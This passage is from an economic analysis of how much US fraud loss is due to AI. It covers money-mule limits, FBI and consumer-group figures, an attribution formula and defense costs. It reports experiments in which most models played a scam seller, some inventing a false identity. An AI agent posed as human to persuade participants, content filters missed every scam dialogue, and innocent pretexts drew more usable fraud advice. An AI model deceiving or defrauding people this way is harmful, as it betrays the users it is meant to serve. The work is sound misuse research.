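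Now suppose that the gang's mules can receive only 30 payments before their banks close the accounts. With human operators, the gang collected 20 payments and never reached this limit. With AI, 80 people are willing to pay, but the gang can collect from only 30 of them. Finding those 30 takes about 7,500 conversations, which cost $1,875, and the profit is $11,625. That is two-thirds more than the gang made with human operators, but without the limit it would have made more than four times as much as it did with them.

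At that point better persuasion is worth very little to the gang, since it could save at most part of the $1,875. Room for one more payment is worth about $390, the $450 the gang keeps minus the cost of the 250 conversations needed to find another payer. If many gangs automate, they will compete for mules, and commissions should rise until mules and their recruiters collect much of what AI saves. The gangs will also pursue the same potential victims, making payers rarer for each gang.

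### Cashing out

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argued before generative AI that mules are the scarce input in unauthorized fraud in the United States. American rules require a bank to refund customers whose money a thief transfers without their consent, and the bank can reverse the transfer while the money is still in the American banking system. A thief who has broken into an account therefore sends, say, $100 to a mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $100 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has $90, and the mule has lost $90. If the mule can't pay, the bank bears the loss.

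Two observations supported the argument that stolen accounts are hard to empty. Stolen bank logins sold for around 5% of the money in the accounts, which makes little sense if emptying them is easy. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while the four largest American asset managers together drew less than 1% of phishing attacks. The asset managers held far more money, but paying a stranger from an investment account was difficult.

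Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small cut in the number of stolen logins would not reduce fraud, because thieves already had more logins than they could use. By the same reasoning, criminals who use AI to steal more logins will not take more money until they also find more mules to move it. Recruiting and managing mules can be important enough to occupy a gang's leader. According to Krebs on Security (2019), this was the main role of Maksim Yakubets, whom US authorities accused of leading a group that stole banking passwords from hundreds of firms.

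The limit is looser for some other frauds. In APP fraud the victim authorizes the payment, which often makes a refund harder to get, but the gang still needs an account to receive the money and has to empty it before the bank acts. When the victim pays in cryptocurrency, nobody can reverse the payment, and the gang needs no mule. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75bn in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. AI's effect on mule supply is also uncertain. Recruiting mules with fake job offers is a persuasion task, and forged documents can help a gang open accounts in invented names.

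### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link, usually to steal a password. Spear phishing adds facts about the target, which used to take a person considerable time to collect. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do this work. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

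| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The AI emails cost about four cents each, whereas researching and writing a personal email by hand took 34 minutes. But the human experts got a 54% click rate by sending everyone in their group the same message about research jobs. For a small, uniform audience, one good template did as well as individual research. Heiding and colleagues expect templates to do worse with larger and more varied audiences, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 73%.

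Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences. Nobody in the experiment gave up a password or lost money, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what happens after the click.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with only email addresses, automatically gathered personal information about their owners, and tested the resulting emails on 7,700 people. Personalized emails nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about three cents each, according to the security-training company Phishing Tackle. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen reported that AI-written phishing deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. This is far below the 54% in the earlier university study, which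 suggests that results depend heavily on the audience and the message.

The effect of personal details is also uncertain. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails at four levels of personalization. The most personalized emails were rated 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalized on a 100-point scale, a modest difference. Participants only stated whether they would open the link.

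Personalization isn't always profitable, even if it triples the click rate. If payments rise in proportion to clicks, spending three cents to personalize an email adds twice what the generic version would have earned, so the generic version must earn at least 1.5 cents for the spending to pay off. For a gang that keeps $450 per payment, that means at least one payment per 30,000 generic emails. Mass spam may well fall below that rate, so personalization is more attractive for frauds with large payments or well-chosen targets.

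### Experiments with AI conversation

The savings should be larger in frauds that need weeks of conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested this in a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp. Each participant chatted for at least 15 minutes a day with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that added typing errors, delayed its replies and followed a human sleep schedule. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app.

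Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and 4 (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. This does not show that AI outperforms professional scammers, because the human partners were university staff without a professional's months of practice in manipulating people. The humans also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. The participants had agreed to talk every day, so the experiment could not measure how many strangers would have ignored the first message. Agreeing to install a free app is also much easier than agreeing to send $10,000.

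*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) examines a short scam instead. A seller on an online marketplace offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $70 in advance, or $35 now and $35 on arrival, and never delivers. In November 2026, Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten current models play the seller in 1,200 conversations, without trying to bypass their safety training. In each conversation, the model playing the seller also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded.

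The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. One model refused every time, and some others sold honestly or warned the buyer, but eight of the ten almost always played the seller's part. When a model played along, the three less suspicious buyers paid in 87% to 92% of conversations and the guarded one in 21%. The guarded buyer wanted to know who the seller was, and some models invented a name and phone number in response.

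Squire wrote the buyers to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee, and says they are not comparable to humans, so these percentages do not show how often real people would pay. The finding about cost is more robust. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 for both sides, or 1.5 cents each. Even if only one real buyer in 1,000 paid, the conversations would cost about $15 for each $70 taken. The experiment leaves out creating the marketplace listing, keeping an account past the platform's moderation, and moving the money, which are now likely to be the harder parts.

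### Does AI advice help would-be fraudsters?

AI could also bring new people into fraud by telling beginners what to do, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found little sign of this. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models sequences of twelve questions, from planning to avoiding detection, about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Another model graded the 20,088 answers on a six-point scale that the team developed with law enforcement experts.

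On practical usefulness, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. Asking under an innocent pretext, such as a security presentation, raised the average score by 0.86 points.

This is the best evidence that people overstate AI's contribution to fraud, but it has limits. The average covers all 14 models, while a criminal needs only one that cooperates. Of the answers from the two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, 22.5% were immediately usable. The questions were fixed in advance, the attempts to get around safeguards were simple, and the models produced only text, not cloned voices or fake video. The newest models tested were from 2025.

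Unlike Squire and Gressel, Mai and colleagues tested know-how, which an organized gang already has. The compounds train recruits with detailed playbooks and scripts, so a chatbot's advice on how to run a romance scam would add little. But a chatbot that holds the conversation replaces the compounds' largest group of workers, so it could save them a lot on labor even if its advice is weak.

### What criminals do with AI now

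The interviews give the most direct evidence of adoption. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators used it to draft replies to victims' messages, polish their tone and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. According to the interviews, using AI lets a gang contact more people and each worker hold more conversations.

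Fewer insiders, under 35%, described automation pilots such as AI-written opening messages or one worker running many chats at once, and none reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff handled the final stage themselves because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The interviewees were recruited through charities and survivor networks, so they are not a random sample of scammers.

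Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because forced labor was still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. The harm to these workers is a separate social cost. Squire's 1.5 cents is for a marketplace scam, which is over in three or four exchanges. A romance scam costs more because it runs for weeks and the model has to process the history repeatedly. The obstacle is probably shrinking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. Developers' safeguards don't raise the cost much either. Three widely used content filters detected none of the 250 simulated romance-scam dialogues that Gressel and colleagues gave them, because the messages are friendly and look harmless.

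AI developers publish reports on misuse of their models. Mai and colleagues cite 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and say that criminals are reportedly using models to profile victims, write phishing campaigns and get remote jobs under false identities. Such reports show that these uses exist, but not how common they are or whether they made money. Each developer sees only its own customers, and incident reports in general rarely identify the model the criminals used.

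Chainalysis compared scam operations whose cryptocurrency wallets paid sellers of AI tools with operations whose wallets did not, and found that the buyers took in several times as much on average. This is a vendor's figure, since Chainalysis sells tracing services, and it may not measure the effect of AI. Large, well-run gangs can afford more tools of every kind, so buying AI may be a sign of success instead of its cause. The comparison group probably used AI as well, since an ordinary ChatGPT account leaves no trace on the blockchain. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools, and compare them over the same months with similar gangs that did not.

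## Working out how much of the loss is due to AI

American individuals and businesses lost roughly $90bn to fraud in 2025. The AI-attributable loss is the part they would not have lost if the criminals had not had AI. Published figures usually measure either the losses in all cases where criminals used AI or the losses in cases where the victim noticed the AI, both of which are easier to count.

Suppose a country loses $100m to fraud in a year, and criminals used AI in cases worth $60m. Most victims never realized AI was involved, so complaints that mention it add up to only $5m. Without AI, the criminals would have used handwritten messages and human callers, and would still have taken $90m. The loss due to AI is then $10m, which is a sixth of the losses in cases where criminals used AI and twice the losses in complaints that mention it.

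The total loss from frauds that used AI is a rough upper bound on the loss due to AI, since AI can hardly cause losses in frauds that didn't use it. The exception is a gang that uses the time AI saves on one fraud to run another by hand. The total loss from frauds in which victims noticed AI is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### The formula

Let L be the present loss and u the proportional increase that AI has caused. Without AI, the loss would have been L / (1 + u). Subtracting that from L gives:

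AI-attributable loss = L × u / (1 + u)

| Increase caused by AI (u) | Loss without AI | AI-attributable loss | Share of the $90bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85.7bn | $4.3bn | 4.8% |
| 20% | $75bn | $15bn | 16.7% |
| 50% | $60bn | $30bn | 33.3% |

Multiplying L by u is correct only for a forecast, where the starting figure doesn't yet include the increase. Here, with u at 50%, it would give $45bn, when the right answer is $30bn. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this way in a forecast, calculating that a further 20% rise on $500bn of cybercrime would add $100bn a year. If the $500bn already included a 20% increase from AI, AI's part of it would be $83bn.

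The increase u counts only money taken from victims, so a gang that sends twice as many messages but can cash out only a few more payments has a small u. The formula also assumes that criminals lose their AI while defenders keep theirs. The net effect of AI on fraud is therefore smaller than u, and could be negative if banks and email filters gain more from AI than criminals do.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

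The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted complaints involving AI for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893m (4.3% of all reported losses). Investment scams accounted for $632m of those losses. The report gives the type of crime for only 13,496 of the AI complaints and $799m of the losses.

The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed, believed and thought worth writing down.

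The FBI's tagging misses most uses of AI because victims cannot see that the person writing to them is pasting in a chatbot's replies. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost complainants $7.2bn in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to the Southeast Asian scam compounds. If the ChatGPT users whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed there were typical, criminals used AI in the scams behind most of that $7.2bn. The full $7.2bn is about eleven times the losses that the FBI tagged as involving AI across all investment scams.

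The tag can also overstate the losses AI caused. Its definition would cover a fake investment scheme that promises profits from an AI trading program, even if the criminals used no AI. Investment scams make up 71% of the tagged losses, so the effect could be large. Some victims may also blame AI wrongly, and others would have paid a human caller just as readily. Press coverage has blurred these distinctions. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632m as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893m "a floor, not a ceiling". The $893m is probably a floor for losses where AI was present, but not for losses AI caused.

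Comparing tagged with untagged complaints doesn't reveal the effect either:

| Average reported loss, 2025 | Complaints tagged as AI | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Tech support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and similar | $30,000 | $40,000 |

AI-tagged losses were larger in two types and smaller in the other two. The business email figure is based on 135 tagged complaints, so a few large cases could explain it. The tagged cases also did not fall on an unusual group of victims. According to PPC Land, people aged 60 and over bore $352m of the AI-tagged losses, or 39%, close to their 37% share of all reported losses.

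### The Consumer Federation's $6.3bn

The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the $893m by 7.1 to correct for victims who don't report, which gave $6.3bn. Its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the national total.

The FBI's $20.877bn total already includes the $893m in losses tagged as AI-related, because the FBI gives each complaint one crime type and can add the AI tag only after choosing that type. The Consumer Federation multiplied both figures by 7.1, so its $148.2bn estimate already includes the $6.3bn for AI. A reader who followed the press release would add the two to get $154.5bn, counting the AI cases twice. The $148.2bn also includes the $80.7bn cryptocurrency figure, which overlaps heavily with the AI figure because $659m of the $893m also involved cryptocurrency.

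The multiplier accounts for victims who never complained, but not for people who complained without knowing that AI was involved. The 7.1 figure is also probably too high for dollar losses, so a better estimate of the losses where victims noticed AI is 4.3% of the $90bn central estimate, or about $4bn. This assumes that victims who don't complain notice AI as often as those who do.

### Why a 20% rise would not show in national totals

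Lukosiute and colleagues put the world's cybercrime losses between $100bn and $1tn. The width of that range is nine times the $100bn that a 20% rise would add, and they conclude that the uncertainty is too large to detect such a rise in national or global totals. This is awkward for policy because some AI companies have set $100bn of damage as the threshold at which a model's risks call for extra safeguards.

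Changes over time can be more reliable than levels, since an error that repeats every year cancels out. But the yearly changes in fraud are large and erratic. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021, 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. If AI had raised fraud by 20% over the last three years, it would have added about 6 percentage points to growth each year, which is less than the growth rate usually varies from one year to the next.

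Extending the earlier trend doesn't help estimate AI's share of losses. Reported losses grew by 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, before criminals had ChatGPT, and by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Had the earlier pace continued, losses in 2025 would have been almost $40bn, about twice the reported figure, which could be misread as evidence that AI had halved fraud.

Using bigger surveys to measure the rise in fraud would be expensive. Judging by the width of Gallup's confidence interval, a survey would need around a quarter of a million respondents in each of two years to have a good chance of detecting a 20% rise, and Gallup had 5,173. Even a survey that large would show that fraud had grown but not why.

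### Indirect evidence

Total losses can't show how much is due to AI, so Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking signs of AI use in a representative set of crimes and having a standing panel of experts judge the combined effect. Several such signs already exist.

#### AI-written email

Researchers from the email security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago trained tools to detect AI-written text and applied them to malicious and unwanted emails sent from February 2022 onwards. Channel Insider reports that by April 2025, criminals were using AI in 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks. Nobody can know for certain who wrote an email, but researchers can check the tools on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the tools should label almost none of those as AI-written.

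Of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints the FBI received in 2025, 135 (0.5%) mentioned AI. The AI-written share of attacks in the email data was more than 25 times higher, which gives a measure of how much AI use victims miss. The comparison is rough because the email data cover attempts, whereas most of the complaints come from people who lost money.

The 14% is also far from a causal estimate. AI-written emails in the study were more formal and had fewer errors than human ones, but they were no more urgent or emotionally manipulative. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to use AI to test which wording works best. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly use AI to get past spam filters and reduce mistakes. Reaching more inboxes should bring in some extra victims.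 But in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails got no more clicks than those written by human experts, so many of these attacks would probably have done about as well without AI.

#### Trends by type of fraud

If AI were driving losses, the frauds that depend most on persuasion should have grown fastest since 2023.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2023 | Reported losses, 2025 | Change |
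|---|---|---|---|
| Tech support | $0.92bn | $2.13bn | +131% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39bn | $0.80bn | +102% |
| Investment | $4.57bn | $8.65bn | +89% |
| Card and check fraud | $0.17bn | $0.28bn | +63% |
| Romance and similar | $0.65bn | $0.93bn | +42% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $3.05bn | +3% |
| All complaints | $12.5bn | $20.9bn | +67% |

The growth of different types of fraud only partly fits the pattern we would expect if AI were driving it. Impersonation and investment scams grew faster than the total. Romance fraud, which needs the most conversation, grew more slowly than card fraud, which needs the least. Business email compromise barely grew, although AI can copy a manager's writing and voice. Phishing complaints fell by 36% over the same two years, although AI makes phishing messages easier to write and so should have led to more phishing.

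*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends measuring phishing before and after the release of popular generative AI systems to isolate AI's effect. The table can't show this effect because it starts in 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. A better test would extend each row back several years and compare two groups of frauds, those that AI helps a lot and those that it hardly helps. Other changes would still affect the comparison. For example, a rise in cryptocurrency prices makes fake cryptocurrency investments easier to sell.

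#### Scam labor

Changes in the scam compounds could reveal more, because AI affects labor, their largest expense. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that syndicates will need fewer people if AI is cheaper than forced labor, but may traffic more if it makes each worker much more productive.

Headcount is therefore ambiguous without takings per worker, and the available figures for those are too rough to resolve this. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body, estimated takings of $63.9bn a year based on about $350 per worker per day, but Lukosiute and colleagues couldn't find a source for the $350. Their own estimates ran from under $1bn to $300bn, depending on whether they used ransoms or the monthly quotas that workers described.

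The price at which gangs sell workers to one another may be a better indicator, since it should reflect how much the buyer expects a worker to earn. A falling price would suggest that AI is replacing workers, while a rising price would suggest that AI is making them more valuable. Police raids and border closures also affect the price, so researchers would need to compare it across several places.

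#### Languages and countries

AI should help criminals most where language used to be a barrier. Suppose, using invented figures, that fraud since 2022 had grown by 70% in Finnish or Japanese and by 40% in English. The ratio of 1.7 to 1.4 would suggest that better translation had added 21% to fraud in Finnish or Japanese. This estimate would miss any effect that AI has in every language, such as making conversations with victims cheaper.

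Barracuda's data can't provide such a test because most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. A comparison of countries would also have to account for differences in payment systems, since a country that introduces instant transfers may see more fraud whether or not criminals use AI.

### What Deloitte's $40bn forecast assumes

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte projected that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40bn in 2027, up from $12.3bn in 2023. The $40bn is a projection of all fraud losses, though people often quote it as the cost of AI fraud. Its starting point is close to the $12.5bn that victims reported to the FBI in 2023, so it also leaves out unreported losses.

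Deloitte gave the growth rate as 32% a year, although reaching exactly $40bn takes 34%. The part due to AI depends on how fast losses would have grown without it, which can't be worked out from the headline figure. If losses would have grown by 10% a year without AI, it would account for $22bn of the $40bn, but only $5bn if they would have grown by 30%.

Reported losses were $20.9bn in 2025, slightly below the $22bn that the projection implies, and would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40bn in 2027. Growth at that rate wouldn't confirm that AI was responsible, since losses grew faster before generative AI was widely available.

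### Three AI shares to use in an estimate

The shares below are judgments. They start from the four types of fraud in which persuading individuals is most of the work: investment, tech support, romance and government impersonation. These made up 60% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and their losses rose by 91% from 2023. Applying the formula to them, and assuming no effect on other fraud, gives:

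| Case | Increase caused by AI in the four types | AI share of all losses | Amount of the $90bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 3% | $2.7bn |
| Central | 20% | 10% | $9bn |
| High | 100% | 30% | $27bn |

In the low case, AI accounts for about a tenth of the growth in these four types since 2023. This would be right if criminals mainly use AI to write messages they would have written anyway, and if money mules and bank freezes limit what they can collect. In the high case, AI accounts for slightly more than all of the growth, which is hard to reconcile with how fast fraud was growing before.

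In the central case, AI accounts for about a third of the growth in losses. AI makes scam workers more productive, and cryptocurrency payments let gangs collect more of the extra money. But scam compounds had automated little when Gressel and colleagues studied them, and romance fraud has grown slowly.

Assuming a 5% increase in all other fraud would add about two percentage points to each share. The shares apply to 2025 and should probably be higher for 2026, because automated conversation has kept getting cheaper.

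## Counting defense spending and indirect costs

The AI shares apply only to money taken from victims. People also spend money to prevent fraud and give things up because they fear it. No one files a complaint about these costs, so an estimator has to decide which ones to count before looking for a figure.

Defense spending can be counted as a cost of fraud if it would stop when fraud disappeared. A bank would close its fraud desk, for example, but keep its door locks and backup systems. The part due to AI is the spending that would stop if criminals lost their AI. That amount is much smaller, because banks and companies had most of their defenses before criminals had chatbots.

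### Who pays for defense

| Who pays | What for | Where to find a figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Payment monitoring, fraud staff, case handling | Trade-body and regulator surveys, annual reports | The same teams often enforce money-laundering rules |
| Merchants | Screening orders, contesting disputed payments | Merchant surveys, prices of screening services | Disputed payments themselves are losses, not defense |
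| Online platforms | Reviewing advertisements and accounts | Staff numbers, regulators' cost estimates | Reviewers also handle other kinds of abuse |
| Telephone companies | Blocking calls, verifying callers | Regulators' cost estimates, company filings | The same filters stop legal but unwanted calls |
| Government | Police, prosecutors, courts, consumer agencies | Budgets multiplied by the share of staff time spent on fraud | Budgets follow agencies, not crimes |
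| Households | Security software, time spent on precautions | Surveys | Most of the software guards against viruses |

Adding up the rows can count the same dollar twice. If a bank buys $1m of software from a security company, the bank's spending and the company's sales are the same $1m. Refunds are transfers, so they don't belong in any row. When new rules require banks to refund more victims, as in the UK, only spending on the staff and systems that process the claims is a defense cost.

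### From $200bn of security sales to $100bn of defense

Lukosiute and colleagues took a shortcut by starting from global spending on cybersecurity products and services. Three market research firms estimated this at $154.6bn, $193bn and $244.4bn for 2024. The researchers couldn't check the firms' methods because the full reports were too expensive to buy, and they settled on about $200bn.

Security companies also sell help after an attack, which the researchers had already counted in their $200bn of business losses. To avoid counting it twice, they removed it from the sales figure. They didn't know how sales divide between prevention and cleanup, so they assumed half each, which gives $100bn for defense.

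If prevention makes up between a quarter and three quarters of sales, the lowest and highest sales figures give a range of $39bn to $183bn for prevention spending. The researchers' own business estimate, which includes $125bn of cleanup costs, offers a rough check. If firms had bought all of that cleanup from security companies, $75bn of the $200bn in sales would be left for prevention. But cleanup also includes legal fees, replacement devices and new staff, so prevention may well make up more than half of sales.

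Dividing the $100bn by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one, gives about $26bn for the United States. This is a poor measure of spending against fraud. It includes products such as firewalls, which keep out spies and ransomware gangs as well as card thieves, and invoices don't show how much of the price is for stopping fraud. It also omits the salaries of a company's own security staff and of the bank employees who phone customers about suspicious payments.

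Assigning part of defense spending to AI is harder still. A company would buy an email filter whether or not criminals used chatbots. Only spending added because of AI counts, such as a tool for detecting cloned voices, and total sales figures don't show it separately.

### Costs per fraud in England and Wales

The Home Office's figures are more useful because they cover fraud specifically. Cornwell and Watkins estimate separate averages for individuals and businesses, grouped by when the costs arise:

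| Cost per fraud | Against an individual | Against a business |
|---|---|---|
| In anticipation of fraud | £274 | £1,145 |
| As a consequence of fraud | £2,255 | £763 |
| In response to fraud | £354 | £262 |
| Total | £2,884 | £2,170 |

The first and last rows of costs are defense spending, which makes up 22% of the cost of a fraud against an individual and 65% of the cost of a fraud against a business. Multiplying business losses by a ratio taken from frauds against individuals would therefore badly underestimate what firms spend on defense.

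Fraud cost individuals £9.2bn and businesses £5.2bn in the year to March 2024, a total of £14.4bn, according to Rowe's trade-press article *Fraud against businesses costs £5.2 billion a year*. The National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud* (2022) gave a much lower figure for individuals, £4.7bn. That was the Home Office's latest estimate at the time, but it used data and prices from 2015–16, and the department had no reliable figure for businesses. *Fraudemic* (2023), by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, put the cost to individuals at up to £12.8bn in 2021–22. These estimates use different prices and methods, so they can't show how fast fraud has grown.

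The Home Office's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* puts the number of frauds against individuals at over 4 million in the year to September 2025. At an average of £2,884 each, they cost at least £11.5bn, assuming the mix of frauds hasn't changed. That assumption is doubtful because, according to the Office for National Statistics, consumer, advance-fee and similar frauds rose by 88% between the years to March 2017 and March 2025, while bank and credit account fraud stayed about the same.

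#### Scaling the British figures to the United States

Until someone adds up what each payer spends in the United States, British averages can provide an estimate. Dividing the £9.2bn total by the average of £2,884 per fraud gives about 3.2 million frauds against individuals. Banks spent £492 on each one, or £1.6bn in all. The American economy is roughly nine times as large as that of England and Wales, which implies about $18bn in equivalent American spending.

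Scaling by losses gives a higher estimate. British banks spent 49p for each £1 that criminals took from individuals. Applying that ratio to the $80bn central estimate for American individuals gives $39bn. This is higher because Americans lose more than twice as much as Britons do, relative to the size of their economy. The same two methods give $5bn and $11bn for police, courts and prisons.

The range for businesses is just as wide, because the number of frauds is uncertain. The average cost across all frauds is £2,707, which implies that three quarters were against individuals and about 1.05 million were against businesses. But dividing the £5.2bn total for business fraud by its £2,170 average gives 2.4 million, probably because the total includes costs that the average leaves out. Defense against business fraud therefore cost between £1.5bn and £3.4bn, or $17bn to $39bn at American scale.

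### What households spend on protection

Surveys are the main way to measure what households spend on defense. Riek, Böhme and colleagues (*Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, 2016) surveyed about 6,400 internet users in six European countries. They asked about seven types of crime over five years, spending on security software, and time spent learning about the software and installing it. They valued that time at each country's median hourly wage.

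| Cost per internet user over five years | Victims' losses | Protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €32 | €264 | 8.4 |
| Italy | €23 | €181 | 7.8 |
| Germany | €49 | €332 | 6.8 |
| Poland | €17 | €97 | 5.8 |
| United Kingdom | €50 | €228 | 4.6 |
| Estonia | €14 | €42 | 3.0 |

Time accounts for €252 of the €332 in Germany. The estimate is rough because it depends on a question with only four broad answers, the highest being more than 20 hours a year.

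The ratios are also too high. Riek and colleagues based their money figures on the median so that a few large answers would not dominate. The median describes a typical person well, but a national total requires the mean. For scams, their mean loss was about four times the median-based figure. If all money losses in the UK were four times as large, and protection spending also used the mean, losses would be about €118 and protection €274. The ratio would fall from 4.6 to 2.3, so protection would still cost more than crime.

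Much of this protection has little to do with fraud. In each country, 49% to 68% of respondents had experienced malicious software, and most would keep their antivirus program if fraud disappeared. At British and German rates, American adults would spend $13bn to $20bn a year on protection of all kinds, before adjusting for inflation since 2015. The cybersecurity sales figure already includes some of this spending.

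### Blocked payments and lost time

Fraud defenses also burden honest customers when a bank blocks or delays a genuine payment. Suppose a hypothetical bank handles 10 million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software stops 700 of the frauds but also blocks 0.2% of the honest payments. That is about 20,000 honest payments a month, or about 29 for every fraud stopped.

If each customer spends ten minutes sorting out the problem and their time is worth $14.50 an hour, the cost is about $48,000 a month, or $69 per fraud stopped. Suppose also that 2,000 customers give up on what they were buying. The social cost of each abandoned purchase is what it was worth to the customer beyond its price. If that is $20 on average, the abandoned purchases add $40,000. The shops' lost sales are a poor measure of this cost because many customers spend the money elsewhere.

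cost to honest users = people affected × time lost × value of time + abandoned purchases × lost value of each

Banks can supply most of these numbers, because they learn which blocked payments were genuine when customers confirm them. The cost of delays should be estimated separately. Delaying a $1,000 payment for a day costs about 14 cents in interest at 5% a year, but delaying the deposit on a house can make the sale collapse. The average cost of a delay should include those rare, expensive cases.

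Training also takes time. An hour a year for each of roughly 160 million American workers, valued at $30 an hour, would cost $4.8bn, which company accounts would record as ordinary wages.

### When security advice costs more than fraud

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice. He compared the effort that advice demands from everybody with the losses of the few who become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, perfect protection saves an average of six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack.

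His main example was the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. He estimated American phishing losses at $60m a year, which is 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Even at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that is worth less than three minutes of a person's time per year. At twice the minimum wage, one minute a day from every user would cost:

180 million × $14.50 × 365 ÷ 60 = $15.9bn a year

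This is about 265 times the losses the advice could prevent. Because American banks refund unauthorized transfers, users who made the effort would also gain almost nothing. He objected that experts treated users' time as free and added new instructions without removing old ones, but he didn't call the advice useless.

The calculation gives a different result for fraud as a whole today. The central estimate of $80bn a year in losses by individuals comes to about $300 per American adult. If all 267 million adults spent a minute a day on precautions, their time would cost $23.6bn a year at the same $14.50 an hour. The precautions would be worth that cost if they prevented at least 29% of the losses, or a smaller share if distress and lost work also count. At $30 an hour, they would have to prevent 61%. Victims of APP fraud often get no refund, so they also have more reason to take precautions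 than the bank customers Herley described.

A minute a day is still a lot to ask, and few pieces of advice could prevent a quarter of all fraud. Herley's method remains the right way to judge advice. Rules that apply rarely, such as calling a relative back before sending money, do better under it because they take no time on days when nobody asks for money.

### AI raises some defense costs and lowers others

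For a long time, people could confirm someone's identity at no cost by recognizing their voice. Cloned voices and live face-swapping make this less reliable, so people need other checks. A family can agree on a password, a company can call suppliers back on a known number, and a bank that accepts a customer's voice as a login can switch to another method. Each check takes little time or money, but a very large number of people would have to perform it.

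If these checks took an average of one minute a week per American adult, they would cost about $3.4bn a year at $14.50 an hour. This figure is only illustrative, but it is more than a third of the central estimate of $9bn in AI-attributable losses. Almost all calls from relatives and colleagues are genuine, so the cost would be largest where people have to verify many of them.

AI also makes defense cheaper. Suppose a bank pays $5 for an employee to review a suspicious payment and 25 cents for an AI system to do it. Reviewing 20,000 payments would cost $5,000 instead of $100,000. The bank might then check 200,000 payments for $50,000. Its spending on reviews would fall by half, but if each check involved a message to the customer, ten times as many honest people would be interrupted. Counting only the bank's spending would show an improvement even if the total cost to society had risen.

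The estimate of AI-attributable losses assumes that defenders keep their AI, so AI-attributable defense spending should include the cost of the new identity checks without subtracting the savings from cheaper reviews. An estimate of AI's overall effect on fraud should count both the cost and the savings.

### Shopping and banking that people avoid

Fear of fraud imposes an indirect cost when it keeps people from useful services. In *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance*, Riek, Böhme and Moore (2015) analyzed a 2012 survey of 17,773 internet users across the European Union. In their statistical model, experience of cybercrime raises a person's sense of risk, which leads them to avoid online services.

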